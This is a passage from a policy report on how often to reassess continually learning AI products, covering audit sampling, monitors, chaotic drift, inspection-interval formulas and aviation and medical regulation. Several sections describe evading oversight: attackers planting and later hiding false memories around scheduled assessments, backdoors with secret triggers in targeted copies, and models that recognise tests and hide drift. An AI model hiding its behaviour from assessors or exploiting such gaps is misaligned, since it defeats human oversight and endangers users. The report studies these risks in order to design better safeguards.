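The odds work as they did for reviewers looking for planted records. If a share p of the copies is unsafe, the chance that n independent audits find none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, 299 audits bring the chance of finding none just below 5%, which gives 95% confidence of finding at least one. The table shows the same calculation for other shares and for a fleet of two million cleaning robots.

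| Share of copies that are unsafe | Unsafe robots in the fleet | Audits needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 29,956 |

The formula does not include fleet size, so audits are cheap per robot for a large producer. If each audit costs €500, 299 audits come to about €150,000, or 7 cents per robot. A producer with only 500 robots, five of them unsafe, would need fewer audits, 225, because the assessors would be examining nearly half the fleet. But those audits would cost €225 per robot. A uniform audit rule would therefore cost small producers the most per robot.

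Even after 299 audits without a failure, the fleet could contain nearly 20,000 unsafe robots.

The calculation assumes that an audit always recognises an unsafe copy. If audits recognise one only half the time, the number needed at p = 1% doubles to 598. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect misses. The changes it measured affected only some aspects of behaviour, so a single overall score would have hidden them, and a model that recognises the test may hide its drift. Reading an assistant's notes cannot replace testing it. Liang and colleagues rated how far each note went beyond what the user had said, and these ratings did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

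Anonymity is harder to provide than the institute's proposal suggests. A robot's map may identify a building even without the owner's name, and an assessor who finds a dangerous robot needs some way to reach its owner. One compromise is to run the tests on the customer's premises and take away only the results.

If owners can refuse an audit, the sample is no longer random. Suppose that 30% of owners of safe robots refuse, but 80% of owners of unsafe ones do, perhaps because they taught the robot to ignore a safety limit that annoyed them. Then only 0.29% of the audited robots are unsafe, although the true share is 1%, and 299 audits have a 42% chance of finding no unsafe robots. The institute accepted that a producer might escape liability when a customer refuses a safety audit. That discourages refusal, but owners who refuse only to protect their data could also lose their claim against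 the producer.

### Rare faults and chosen victims

Random audits work for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 200 of the two million robots have learned something that could kill a child, that may already be far too many, yet 299 audits have only a 3% chance of finding at least one of them. A 95% chance would take nearly 30,000 audits, costing €15 million.

Random sampling is almost useless against an attacker who targets a particular victim. If the attacker corrupts one hospital's copy in a fleet of two million, auditing 299 random copies has a 0.015% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires auditing 95% of the fleet. Even an audit of the corrupted copy would probably miss a behaviour that appears only in response to the attacker's secret trigger.

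Assessors could find a dangerous robot with fewer audits by choosing copies that look suspicious. Suppose a warning signal flags 1% of the fleet, and this group contains 160 of the 200 dangerous robots. Dangerous robots then make up 0.8% of the group, so 373 random audits within it would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor whose warnings could serve this purpose. Before an office assistant answers, the monitor checks whether the memories the assistant has retrieved are likely to cause a violation, such as passing one patient's details to another. In two simulated offices it caught 97% and 98% of violations caused by memory, but roughly half its alarms were false. It also has to read the retrieved memories, so collecting its warnings centrally would reveal something about every customer. The paper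 did not test the monitor against an attacker who knows what it looks for.

### Making customers responsible, or waiting for reports

For high-risk uses, the institute suggested that legal responsibility for a copy's safety could pass from the producer to the customer, who would then have to get the copy evaluated. This protects privacy best, because the customer chooses the assessor and no data has to reach the producer. It also covers every copy, including any that an attacker has targeted. However, evaluating two million robots at €500 each would cost €1 billion, so it makes sense to limit the arrangement to high-risk uses.

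It is fairest where the customer has real control. A large hospital can employ specialists and restrict what its copy learns from, but a nursery can do neither, and it cannot change the producer's update rule if that is the cause of a problem. The institute's own position on liability, however, places responsibility on the producer. Producers can sometimes avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale, but the institute argued that this defence should not cover harm from a product's own learning, because learning is what the customer paid for.

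The institute also suggested letting reports of safety problems trigger a broad resubmission. A telephone hotline costs little and doesn't intrude on anyone, but like any incident reporting, it depends on somebody noticing the fault. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that exposed login credentials during routine programming work, none flagged the problem. Counting reports also favours companies that hide their hotline number, because they will reach the threshold later than companies that publicise it.

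Reports can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on real messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations increased both with and without memory, as the messages became more sensitive. Even after a well-founded recall, the assessor must still decide which of two million robots to examine, although the reports may suggest where to start.

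### Simulated histories before release

The simulated histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could reveal such faults before any customer has a copy. Evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They would script some of the histories, including attacks. In others, simulated users would react to what the copy did, or the copy would choose its own next step. At regular intervals, the evaluators would measure each copy's capabilities and safety, with learning switched off so that it could not learn from the tests, and then let it continue.

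The results would also serve as training data for a monitor that predicts a copy's later behaviour. Each training example consists of a copy's state at some point, the interactions that followed and the behaviour that evaluators measured afterwards. Once the product is on sale, the monitor might estimate the chance that a particular assistant will stop refusing dangerous requests within a month, and how uncertain that estimate is. A monitor small enough to run on the customer's device could send a warning without sending the data behind it.

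Researchers have tried pausing and testing systems that store what they learn. Alisch and colleagues froze copies of their agents at eleven points and tested them outside the simulated society. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up an assistant's memory from thousands of harmless office messages. After every 200 messages, they gave it the same 40 requests, without letting it save them. The share of requests that led to a violation caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that searched widely through the past, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with one that kept only recent messages. The researchers used requests that had already caused problems in a pilot, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations.

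Simulating users who respond realistically over months is further from being a working method. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that many benchmarks give an agent a finished history and then test it with questions about that history. This measures what the agent can recall, but usually cannot show whether it acquired a new ability during the test.

Forecasting is the least developed part, and none of the work described here predicts what a learning assistant will be like in a month. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a single context window. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes trained forecasters that read one piece of a model's reasoning and predict, for instance, whether it would behave consistently if run again,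 but that model was not learning. The monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built forecasts no further than the next answer.

### When small differences grow

A forecasting monitor relies on similar copies with similar experiences continuing to behave similarly. In a chaotic system they do not. If two states start a small distance d₀ apart, the distance after t steps is roughly

d₀ e^(λt)

where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. When λ is positive, the gap grows exponentially until the two have nothing more in common than any other pair. Suppose the gap between two robots doubles every week. Measuring a robot's state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about ten weeks, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Weather forecasters face the same limit, even though they know the equations well.

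Suppose two identical robots start work in identical offices. One enters the kitchen just as somebody puts down a half-full cup. It clears the cup away, and the cup's owner scolds it. The other arrives a minute later, when the cup is back in its owner's hand. The scolded robot begins to avoid the kitchen, so it gets little practice at telling finished drinks from unfinished ones. The other gets plenty, and starts going in at lunchtime, when people are carrying hot food. The robots learned different habits because of a one-minute difference that no monitor would have treated as important.

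Small differences can also grow inside language models. In experiments reported in *Chaos in reason* (2026), a tiny disturbance to a model's internal state stayed hidden while the disturbed and undisturbed runs produced the same words, but the runs separated quickly once a single word differed. Disturbances don't have to come from users. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) traces some unpredictability to the way computers round numbers, which can make the same model behave differently on different installations.

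Some divergence is due to chance, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed a small model its own output. About 35% of paired runs ended in different states, although neither run had been disturbed. An evaluator who ignored this would mistake randomness for sensitivity to disturbances.

The evidence on learning in the parameters is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing one copy at different points in training. At the very start, altering a single weight was enough to lead the two copies to different solutions. The same changes had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete, and networks that had already been fully trained were far more stable. This is encouraging,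 because a product that learns after release starts from such a network. But more initial training made some language models less stable, and stability varied widely between tasks.

Nobody has established how fast such gaps grow in language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists measuring the exponent as an open problem, and *Chaos in reason* explains that a robust overall estimate is difficult because a model moves from one discrete word to another rather than along a smooth path. Kwok and colleagues found that the gap between their networks did not grow exponentially, so the formula above may be too pessimistic for learning that changes a model's parameters.

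### When learning can settle in more than one place

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Once a copy is near one, further experience tends to keep it there.

Consider how often the veterinary practice's assistant asks for approval before sending a letter. If it asks often, the receptionist gets used to reading drafts and thanks it for the mistakes this catches, so it asks more. If it asks rarely, each question feels like an interruption, the receptionist complains, and it asks less. Let x be the share of letters for which it asks, and suppose that x changes each week to

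x²(3 − 2x)

An assistant that starts out asking 60% of the time moves to 65%, 72% and 80%, and ends up asking every time. One that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28% and 20%, and ends up never asking. An evaluator who started every simulated practice above 50% would see only careful assistants, however many practices the simulation included.

Language models settle into characteristic states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates between copies of the same model ended in a region typical of that model, and selected debates returned to comparable regions when repeated. They also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to a sparse exchange of symbols. This only partly supports the worry, because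 one end state per model would make forecasting easier. However, debating a different model pulled some models away from their usual end state, which suggests that where a copy settles depends on which models it talks to.

As with successful attacks, one example proves that either obstacle exists, but no number of good runs rules it out. The sampling formula applies here too. After 299 simulated histories without a failure, nearly 1% of histories could still go wrong, and even this limit holds only if the simulated users resemble real ones. But simulating another history takes computing time rather than a visit to a customer, so evaluators could more easily run 30,000.

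### Designing copies that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues think both obstacles can be avoided and want developers to choose learning methods that do so. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes two copies more similar each time they learn from the same experience. If each update shrinks the difference between them by 10%, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. Copies with the same experiences therefore become nearly identical, even if they started out different.

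The drawback is that useful differences fade along with harmful ones. Whatever made one assistant different 50 updates ago has faded, including the instruction never to quote prices, unless somebody keeps repeating it. The memory that kept only recent messages in the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues involves a similar tradeoff.

Developers could also influence what the system seeks out. A system that looks for novelty visits more of its possible states, so sandbox testing is more likely to reveal hidden end states, but the system's path becomes more sensitive to small differences. A system that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck in a bad state. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest combining these choices with the limits on accumulated experience and the automatic pauses described earlier. All of these measures are still proposals.

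A sceptic could say that the obstacles are too rare to justify restricting how products learn. The stability of trained networks supports this, as does another experiment in which Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages an assistant had received. Violations generally still rose as memory grew, so what the assistant had stored mattered more than the order it arrived in. If that holds widely, a rough summary of a copy's history may be enough for a useful forecast. But one of the eight memory systems behaved quite differently after a full shuffle, so the result depends on the system's design.

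The opposite objection is that any system general enough to learn from everything will be chaotic and have many end states whatever its developer does. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments on current systems can settle this. The evidence so far gives more hope of forecasting a fleet's average behaviour than a single copy's, but an average is little help with the rare robot that has learned something lethal. Developers are also under no obligation to choose the more predictable designs, and customers may well prefer an assistant that remembers everything.

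## From the four variables to a reassessment date

An official who approves a learning system has to set a date for the next assessment, even when the forecasts are uncertain. Engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s with equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone checks, such as a hospital's standby generator. They weigh the cost of checking against the harm a hidden fault does before anyone finds it.

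### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

Suppose a reassessment costs c, a safe system becomes unsafe λ times a year on average, and an unsafe system does harm worth h a year until someone notices. Assessing it every T years costs c/T a year. A fault is about equally likely to start at any point between two assessments, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The total yearly cost is therefore about

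c/T + hλT/2

Shortening the interval means paying for more assessments but suffering less harm. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (λh))

With c = €50,000, λ = 0.5 (one fault every two years) and h = €2 million, T is √0.1 = 0.316 years, or about 3.8 months. Assessments and harm then cost about €158,000 a year each. Assessing the same system only once a year would raise the cost of harm to €500,000 a year. Quadrupling either the fault rate or the harm halves the best interval to 1.9 months.

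Because the formula takes a square root, an error in λ produces a smaller proportional error in the interval. An official who estimates λ at a quarter of its true value will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%. But if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the interval is ten times too long and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

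The model comes from a 1963 article by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, and Barlow and Proschan's 1965 book *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call its solution the most famous in the field. The original version allows the failure rate to change and produces a series of dates. Nakagawa derives the square-root formula, an approximation for a constant failure rate, in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. Businesses use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock.

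### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the fault rate is constant, that λT is small, and that an assessment takes no time and always detects an unsafe system.

If the rate changes over time, the interval should change with it. A method from Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* sets the number of checks per year at √(hλ(t)/(2c)), where λ(t) is the rate at time t. If a new installation has a rate of 2 for its first few months and 0.5 afterwards, the interval is 1.9 months at first and 3.8 months afterwards. For a system whose risk builds up, the intervals should shorten. In an example from *Inspection Policies*, where the failure rate rises steadily with age, the best first check comes after 206 hours, and the next three follow after gaps of 102, 85 and 75 hours. Learning agents have shown both patterns of risk. The household agents described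 earlier deteriorated mostly at the start, while the customer-service agent was stable for 60 rounds before it became unsafe.

The approximation for small λT works well in the main example, where it gives 3.8 months and Nakagawa's exact equation gives 3.7. It fails badly for a system that becomes unsafe four times a year and does €100,000 of harm per year while unsafe. If an assessment costs €50,000, the approximation gives an interval of six months. But each time an assessor fixes the system, it stays safe for only three months on average, which avoids €25,000 of harm, so no schedule of full assessments is worth its cost. The operator needs a much cheaper check or has to fix whatever keeps making the system unsafe.

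Assessments can also miss faults. If each one misses a share b of unsafe systems, Kaio and Osaki's version of the model gives

T = √(2c(1 − b) / (λh(1 + b)))

If each reassessment misses half of the faults, the best interval in the main example falls from 3.8 months to 2.2, and the lowest total cost rises by 73%. This assumes that each reassessment has an independent chance of finding a fault that earlier ones missed. If the tests don't cover a fault, they will miss it every time, so the money would be better spent on new tests than on running the existing ones more often.

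False alarms also complicate the schedule. In one example from Kaio and Osaki, checks miss 10% of failures and wrongly report a failure 10% of the time. The best schedule puts the first check after 20 time units and later checks every 7.7 units. The first wait is longer because the system is known to work at the start, whereas a system that has passed a check may have a fault that the check missed.

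A slow assessment adds to the harm, however often the system is reassessed. If the assessors take a month to report, every fault lasts a month longer, which costs another €83,000 a year in the main example. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact method for tests that are both slow and unreliable.

### Attackers who know the date

The model fails most seriously when someone can choose when a fault begins. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a tax evader who knows the date of the next inspection and starts paying again just before it. In the same way, someone who plants a false memory in an assistant the day after an assessment gets the whole interval instead of half of it, which doubles the harm from each attack. If the attacker can also delete the memory before each assessment and restore it afterwards, the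 assessors will find nothing. The system in the main example could then be unsafe nearly all year, at a cost of almost €2 million.

A regulator can respond by making an assessment equally likely on every day of the year. With n random assessments a year, a fault lasts 1/n years on average, twice as long as with the same number of evenly spaced ones. Total cost is lowest at √(λh/c) assessments a year, or about 4.5 in the main example. Randomizing raises that lowest cost from €316,000 to €447,000 a year. Even then, the chance of an assessment on any given day is only about 1%, so an attacker who needs a single day will usually succeed.

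Producers may also have an incentive to behave well only when they expect an inspection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of inspections over a longer period, and an inspected party who knows how many remain. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules until the inspections run out. A regulator who promises exactly two surprise assessments a year and uses both by May therefore leaves the producer unsupervised until January. Making an assessment equally likely every day avoids this problem but makes the regulator's budget harder to plan.

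Some game-theory results are more favourable to fixed dates. In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource without immediately seeing each other's moves. *QFlip* (2019) notes uses of the game in managing passwords and encryption keys. For a related game with several components, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that regular defence can be a best response even though the attacker observes every defensive move, because both sides have limited resources. A defender in these games takes back control, whereas an assessor only looks for a problem. Restoring a clean copy of an assistant's memory every Sunday would remove a planted note even if the attacker knew the day, so operators can schedule resets openly and keep test dates secret.

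### How the four variables affect the formula

Each of the institute's variables could change the rate of faults, the harm they do or the assumptions behind the formula.

| Variable | Rate of faults, λ | Yearly harm, h | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of learning | Usually rises with more updates, but depends heavily on their content | Higher if one shared model carries a fault to everyone | The interval may need to change as learning accumulates |
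| Departure from training conditions | Rises after a move or a change in the data | Higher if the new users are more vulnerable | The date of the change is sometimes known in advance |
| Manipulation and malicious use | Rises if outsiders can plant data or memories | Higher if many people can misuse powerful tools | Attackers can exploit a fixed date |
| New research findings | The estimate rises, even if the true rate has not | The estimate rises if the fault is worse than expected | Earlier assessments may have missed the fault |

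Adding the variables' separate effects can give the wrong answer. Suppose a product used only by trusted staff has a fault rate of 0.1 a year if frozen and 0.3 if it learns from large volumes of data. Opening the frozen version to the public raises its rate from 0.1 to 0.2. Adding the two increases gives a rate of 0.4 for a version that is both public and learning. But strangers can plant records in that version's training data, and the large volume makes those records harder to find. If the true rate is 1.5, the best interval under the main example's costs is 2.2 months, not the 4.2 months calculated from a rate of 0.4. These rates are invented, but the interaction is real, because a frozen product cannot learn from planted records and trusted staff are unlikely to plant any.

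Variables can also offset each other. Learning can correct for a shift in conditions or make its effects worse, so the same amount of learning could justify a longer reassessment interval in one hospital and a shorter one in another.

No validated formula combines the four variables into a rate, an amount of harm or an interval. To test one, researchers would have to record the variables for many comparable products, follow those products for years and count how many became unsafe. By contrast, the US Federal Railroad Administration published a method in 1996 for calculating how often to inspect railway equipment so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a certain percentage of units in service have failed. The method assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate across a population of units, which is reasonable for many mechanical parts but not for assistants that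 have each learned different things.

The square-root formula still helps expose the assumptions behind a proposed date. If an assessment costs €50,000, assessing annually is best only when λh is €100,000, for example if a fault occurs once in ten years and does €1 million of harm a year. A producer who asks for annual assessment can be asked to defend those figures.

Officials who don't want to put a price on injuries can limit the time a system spends unsafe. *Inspection Policies* applies this idea to standby generators by finding the longest interval that keeps the chance of a failed generator during a power cut below a chosen limit. For small λT, a system is unsafe for about λT/2 of the time, so a limit of ε gives

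T = 2ε/λ

With λ = 0.5 and a 1% limit on the share of time the system is unsafe, the interval is about 15 days. The cost formula's interval of 3.8 months would leave the system unsafe 8% of the time. The interval set by the limit is also more sensitive to a bad estimate of λ than the cost formula's, since quadrupling λ cuts it to a quarter.

### What research on retraining suggests

Developers face a similar choice when they decide how often to retrain a model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares the cost of retraining with the "staleness cost" of keeping an old model, and introduces an algorithm called CARA to balance them. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, go further by forecasting how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be. Their method retrains when a cautious estimate of total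 future cost is lower with retraining than without.

They compared the forecasting method with CARA and with detectors that call for retraining whenever the data have shifted. On records of Australian electricity prices, one detector retrained about once on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best choice was to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. The forecasting method retrained an average of 2.5 times when it was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive. It had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays.

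In the same results, the version of CARA that retrained when estimated performance crossed a threshold beat the fixed-interval version on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a collection of wildlife photographs.

This supports triggers for faults that show up in a measured error rate, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Regol and colleagues measured average accuracy, while safety assessors often look for rare and serious failures. They also trained their forecasts on results from several earlier periods, which a new product doesn't have. Retraining gives the developer a new model immediately, whereas a reassessment only shows whether the current one needs work.

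### Fixed intervals, triggers and continuous monitoring

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 developers, auditors and researchers, and concludes that assessments should not have a fixed validity period, such as three years, regardless of the system. EU data protection certificates last three years, with yearly checks, provided the certified system does not change substantially. That condition would not have caught a failure at the grocery service Instacart in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought and so reduced the accuracy of a model that suggested replacements for missing products from 93% to 61%.

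The interviewees were not enthusiastic about continuous reassessment either. They said that a round of learning often requires testing the whole system, which few organisations can afford, and that monitoring tools find deviations only after they occur. Some organisations avoided continual learning for this reason. The interviews date from 2022, so the complaints about tools may be out of date, but more frequent updates make the cost of full tests an even bigger obstacle.

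| Approach | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Slow changes and faults that need expert testing | Sudden faults, until the next date, and attacks timed around it | A full assessment even when nothing has changed |
| Trigger | Known events, such as a move, and measured changes | Problems that nobody listed, and changes that stay just below the threshold | False alarms and the staff to investigate them |
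| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in results that arrive quickly | Rare faults, dormant backdoors and harm that takes months to appear | Constant data collection, including private data, and staff to respond |

A schedule and a monitor work better together because scheduled assessments then only have to find the faults the monitor misses. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a similar case, in which a failure eventually shows symptoms but an inspection can find it earlier. Suppose a monitor catches three quarters of the faults in the main example almost immediately. The rate of faults left for scheduled assessments falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so the best interval doubles to 7.6 months. The total cost of assessments and remaining harm falls by €158,000 a year, so the monitor is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But if every false alarm led to a full €50,000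 assessment, four a year would cancel the saving, so a targeted test should come first here too.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, describes software that retrains a model automatically when monitoring detects a problem. A safety trigger should instead pause learning until someone finds the cause, because it may be poisoned or faulty data.

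### An annual date with triggers

The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), from the US think tank the Council on Criminal Justice, combines these approaches for American police forces, courts, prisons and community organisations. It recommends a full reassessment every year for substantial-risk systems, but only before contract renewal for low-risk ones. Substantial-risk systems also need real-time monitoring, and an agency using a complex one should be able to freeze its deployment.

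The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* lists events that require a full reassessment immediately:

- an update that changes the system's core functions, learning processes or decision logic;
- use for a new purpose or population;
- unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or worse performance;
- evidence of bias or other threats to people's rights;
- changes in the law, policy or the human rights environment.

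The first item is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning. Every update to its parameters changes its decision logic slightly, so the item could require constant reassessment or none at all, depending on how strictly it is read. Agencies would need a measured threshold, such as a two-point fall on a fixed safety test compared with the approved version. The UK College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* guidance says police forces should set thresholds that trigger human review and retesting. It also calls for regular tests when no threshold has been crossed, at a frequency proportionate to the risk, but doesn't suggest an interval.

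The council's list covers the institute's second variable well, since a new population or purpose triggers reassessment. It doesn't include attacks or new research. A successful attack might count as unexpected behaviour, but a published attack on a similar product would not trigger reassessment.

The council sets the interval mainly by the possible harm, h. It sorts systems by their effects on liberty and legal rights and by the consequences of errors. How quickly a system learns affects the extra safeguards and may raise its risk class, but substantial-risk systems are due for reassessment every year, whether they learn daily or never. This rule is easy for a small sheriff's office to administer. However, unless the triggers caught many of the faults early, annual reassessment of the system in the main example would cost €550,000 a year in assessments and harm, compared with €316,000 at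 the best interval.

### A hospital triage tool

In an invented example, a hospital tool ranks emergency patients by urgency and learns each month from nurses' corrections. Only staff can use it, and one hospital group shares a single model. Its assessors consider it unsafe if it misses at least five more urgent patients in every hundred than the approved version did. They estimate that it will become unsafe 0.4 times a year, that it will do harm worth €3 million a year while unsafe, and that each assessment will cost €80,000. With these estimates, the cost formula gives a reassessment interval of 4.4 months.

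Assessors have to judge what counts as "unsafe". If they counted two extra missed patients as unsafe, faults would become more frequent but do less harm on average, and the formula could give a different date for the same tool.

The hospital's board then decides that the tool may be unsafe for at most 2% of the time. To meet this limit, the hospital has to shorten the interval to just over five weeks, which costs €800,000 a year. Suppose nurses also check a random sample of rankings every day, and this catches three quarters of faults after a week on average. Those faults make the tool unsafe for about 0.6% of the time. Allowing for the remaining faults, the hospital can reassess every 3.4 months and stay within the limit, at a cost of about €281,000 a year. The daily checks are therefore worth up to €519,000 a year to the hospital, provided they catch that many faults.

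Experience can gradually replace the first guess. Suppose the estimate of 0.4 faults a year carries as much weight as two faults seen in five years of use. After a year without a fault, the new estimate is 2/6, or 0.33, and the cost formula's interval grows from 4.4 to 4.8 months. After a year with one fault, the estimate is 3/6, or 0.5, and the interval shrinks to 3.9 months. Updating the interval this way fits the procedure that the Future of Life Institute proposed, in which officials choose each date at the previous assessment. A year without a fault is much weaker evidence if the tests are poor or the tool has since changed the way it learns.

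Some reassessment dates don't need a formula. If the hospital will replace its patient-record software in October, the assessors should test the tool with the new software before the switch and check it again soon afterwards. They should also bring the next assessment forward if researchers find a fault in the tool's training method. Since outsiders can't easily influence what the tool learns, the hospital can announce its scheduled dates in advance.

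### A consumer assistant with memory

The second invented system is an assistant with 20 million users. The model stays the same between releases, but each user's copy keeps its own memory and can read that person's email. A full assessment, including simulated histories and attacks, costs €400,000.

The estimates here are too uncertain to produce a useful date. A fault affecting many users might appear from once in ten years to ten times a year, depending mostly on what attackers invent. The harm could be from €1 million to €100 million a year. The formula gives an interval of nearly three years at the low end of both ranges and ten days at the high end.

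The geometric midpoint of the range is about 3.4 months, but the costs of being wrong favour a shorter interval. If the low figures are right, assessing every 3.4 months instead of every three years wastes about €1.2 million a year. If the high figures are right, waiting 3.4 months instead of ten days adds about €41 million a year, even after correcting for λT no longer being small. Monthly assessments would cost €4.8 million a year, and whether that is worth paying depends on how seriously the company and its regulator take a worst case that nobody can show to be likely.

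They can reduce the cost by separating the software that every copy shares from the memories that differ. The test with planted marker instructions described earlier covers the most likely route for an attack, and is cheap enough to run every week by emailing test accounts at random times. They can then use full assessments to study how memories change the assistant's behaviour over months, using simulated histories and a sample of volunteers' copies.

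Several events should prompt an earlier test: a new way of storing memories, a connection to another service such as a bank, a confirmed attack, or a published attack that works on a similar assistant. The assistant should be tested before a bank connection is released, even if the last full assessment was a week earlier, because a planted memory that could previously distort a letter could now cause the assistant to transfer money.

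## Freezing, pre-approving or re-certifying a learning product

Regulators have mostly avoided calculating how often to reassess a learning product. For products with a defined purpose, they have taken three other approaches. Aviation authorities keep a certified system frozen while it operates. The FDA can approve a medical device's future changes in advance. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a change that the original assessment did not allow for.

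In principle, a hospital could get an improved triage tool every month under any of these approaches. The approaches differ in who examines each new version and in what happens when the tool or its patients change in a way nobody planned for.

### Aviation keeps learning on the ground

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, separates learned AI, which stays frozen in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The manufacturer shows that a learned system is safe as part of certifying the aircraft. The manufacturer can still collect data in service and train a better version, but it has to show that each new version is safe.

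The FAA acknowledges that this work limits how often a manufacturer can update a learned system. If the work takes three months and the manufacturer prepares one version at a time, the newest training data in each version are at least three months old when that version enters service, and at least six months old when the next version replaces it. Data that old would be a serious drawback for a coding assistant, but their age matters less for a system that recognises runways.

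A neural network that keeps learning in flight is harder to certify than a fixed one. Engineers normally certify an aircraft by tracing the requirements for the whole aircraft down to requirements for its parts. The FAA points out that this tracing fails for a neural network, because nobody can link thousands of individual weights to a requirement such as recognising a runway. Extensive testing may make up for this if the network is fixed. But a network that learns in flight may change between take-off and landing, and nobody can test every possible version.

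The manufacturer would therefore have to show that the learning process itself is safe, or build safety checks into it. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would resemble the repeated assessments that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2020, but the FAA doesn't suggest an interval.

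The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA stated that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process.

EASA's November 2025 specifications are a proposal, so the final rules could differ. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone website, the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An applicant with an excluded system would have no agreed requirements to meet, so the exclusion could work much like a ban.

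In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a draft that widens its technical guidance to cover reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. The draft does not necessarily permit learning in flight, since a developer can complete reinforcement learning in a simulator before certification.

EASA needs its own specifications because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's articles to certain sectors with their own approval systems, including aviation. EASA's proposal adapts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation.

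Freezing removes the first of the institute's variables but leaves the others. The FAA handles changes in operating conditions through the existing safety programme for aircraft in service, as it would for conventional equipment. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale it also wants periodic reassessments, partly to keep systems in line with technological advances. This is the closest anyone in the aviation debate comes to the institute's fourth variable, but the association doesn't give an interval either.

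Systems built on language models could be hard to classify as learned or learning AI. Suppose an assistant for maintenance crews has fixed weights but saves notes from every repair. It should probably count as learning AI because its behaviour changes in operation, but an inspector who checked only the weights would classify it as learned.

Freezing suits aviation because one error can kill hundreds of people and many of the conditions a system has to recognise change slowly. It would have suited the hospital with the failing sepsis alarm much less, because that hospital needed a new version within weeks of the pandemic arriving.

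### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Medical software can benefit more from frequent changes, because patients, equipment and record-keeping vary between hospitals and over time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can agree on changes to an AI device with the agency before selling it. These recommendations are not binding. The FDA issued an earlier version in December 2024.

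A predetermined change plan has three parts. The table applies them to the hospital triage tool, with invented details.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Monthly retraining on nurses' corrections, with no new kinds of input |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce each change | Test every version on cases that nobody used for training, and reject it if it misses more urgent patients than the approved version, beyond a set margin |
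| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better rankings for local patients, against the danger of learning the nurses' mistakes |

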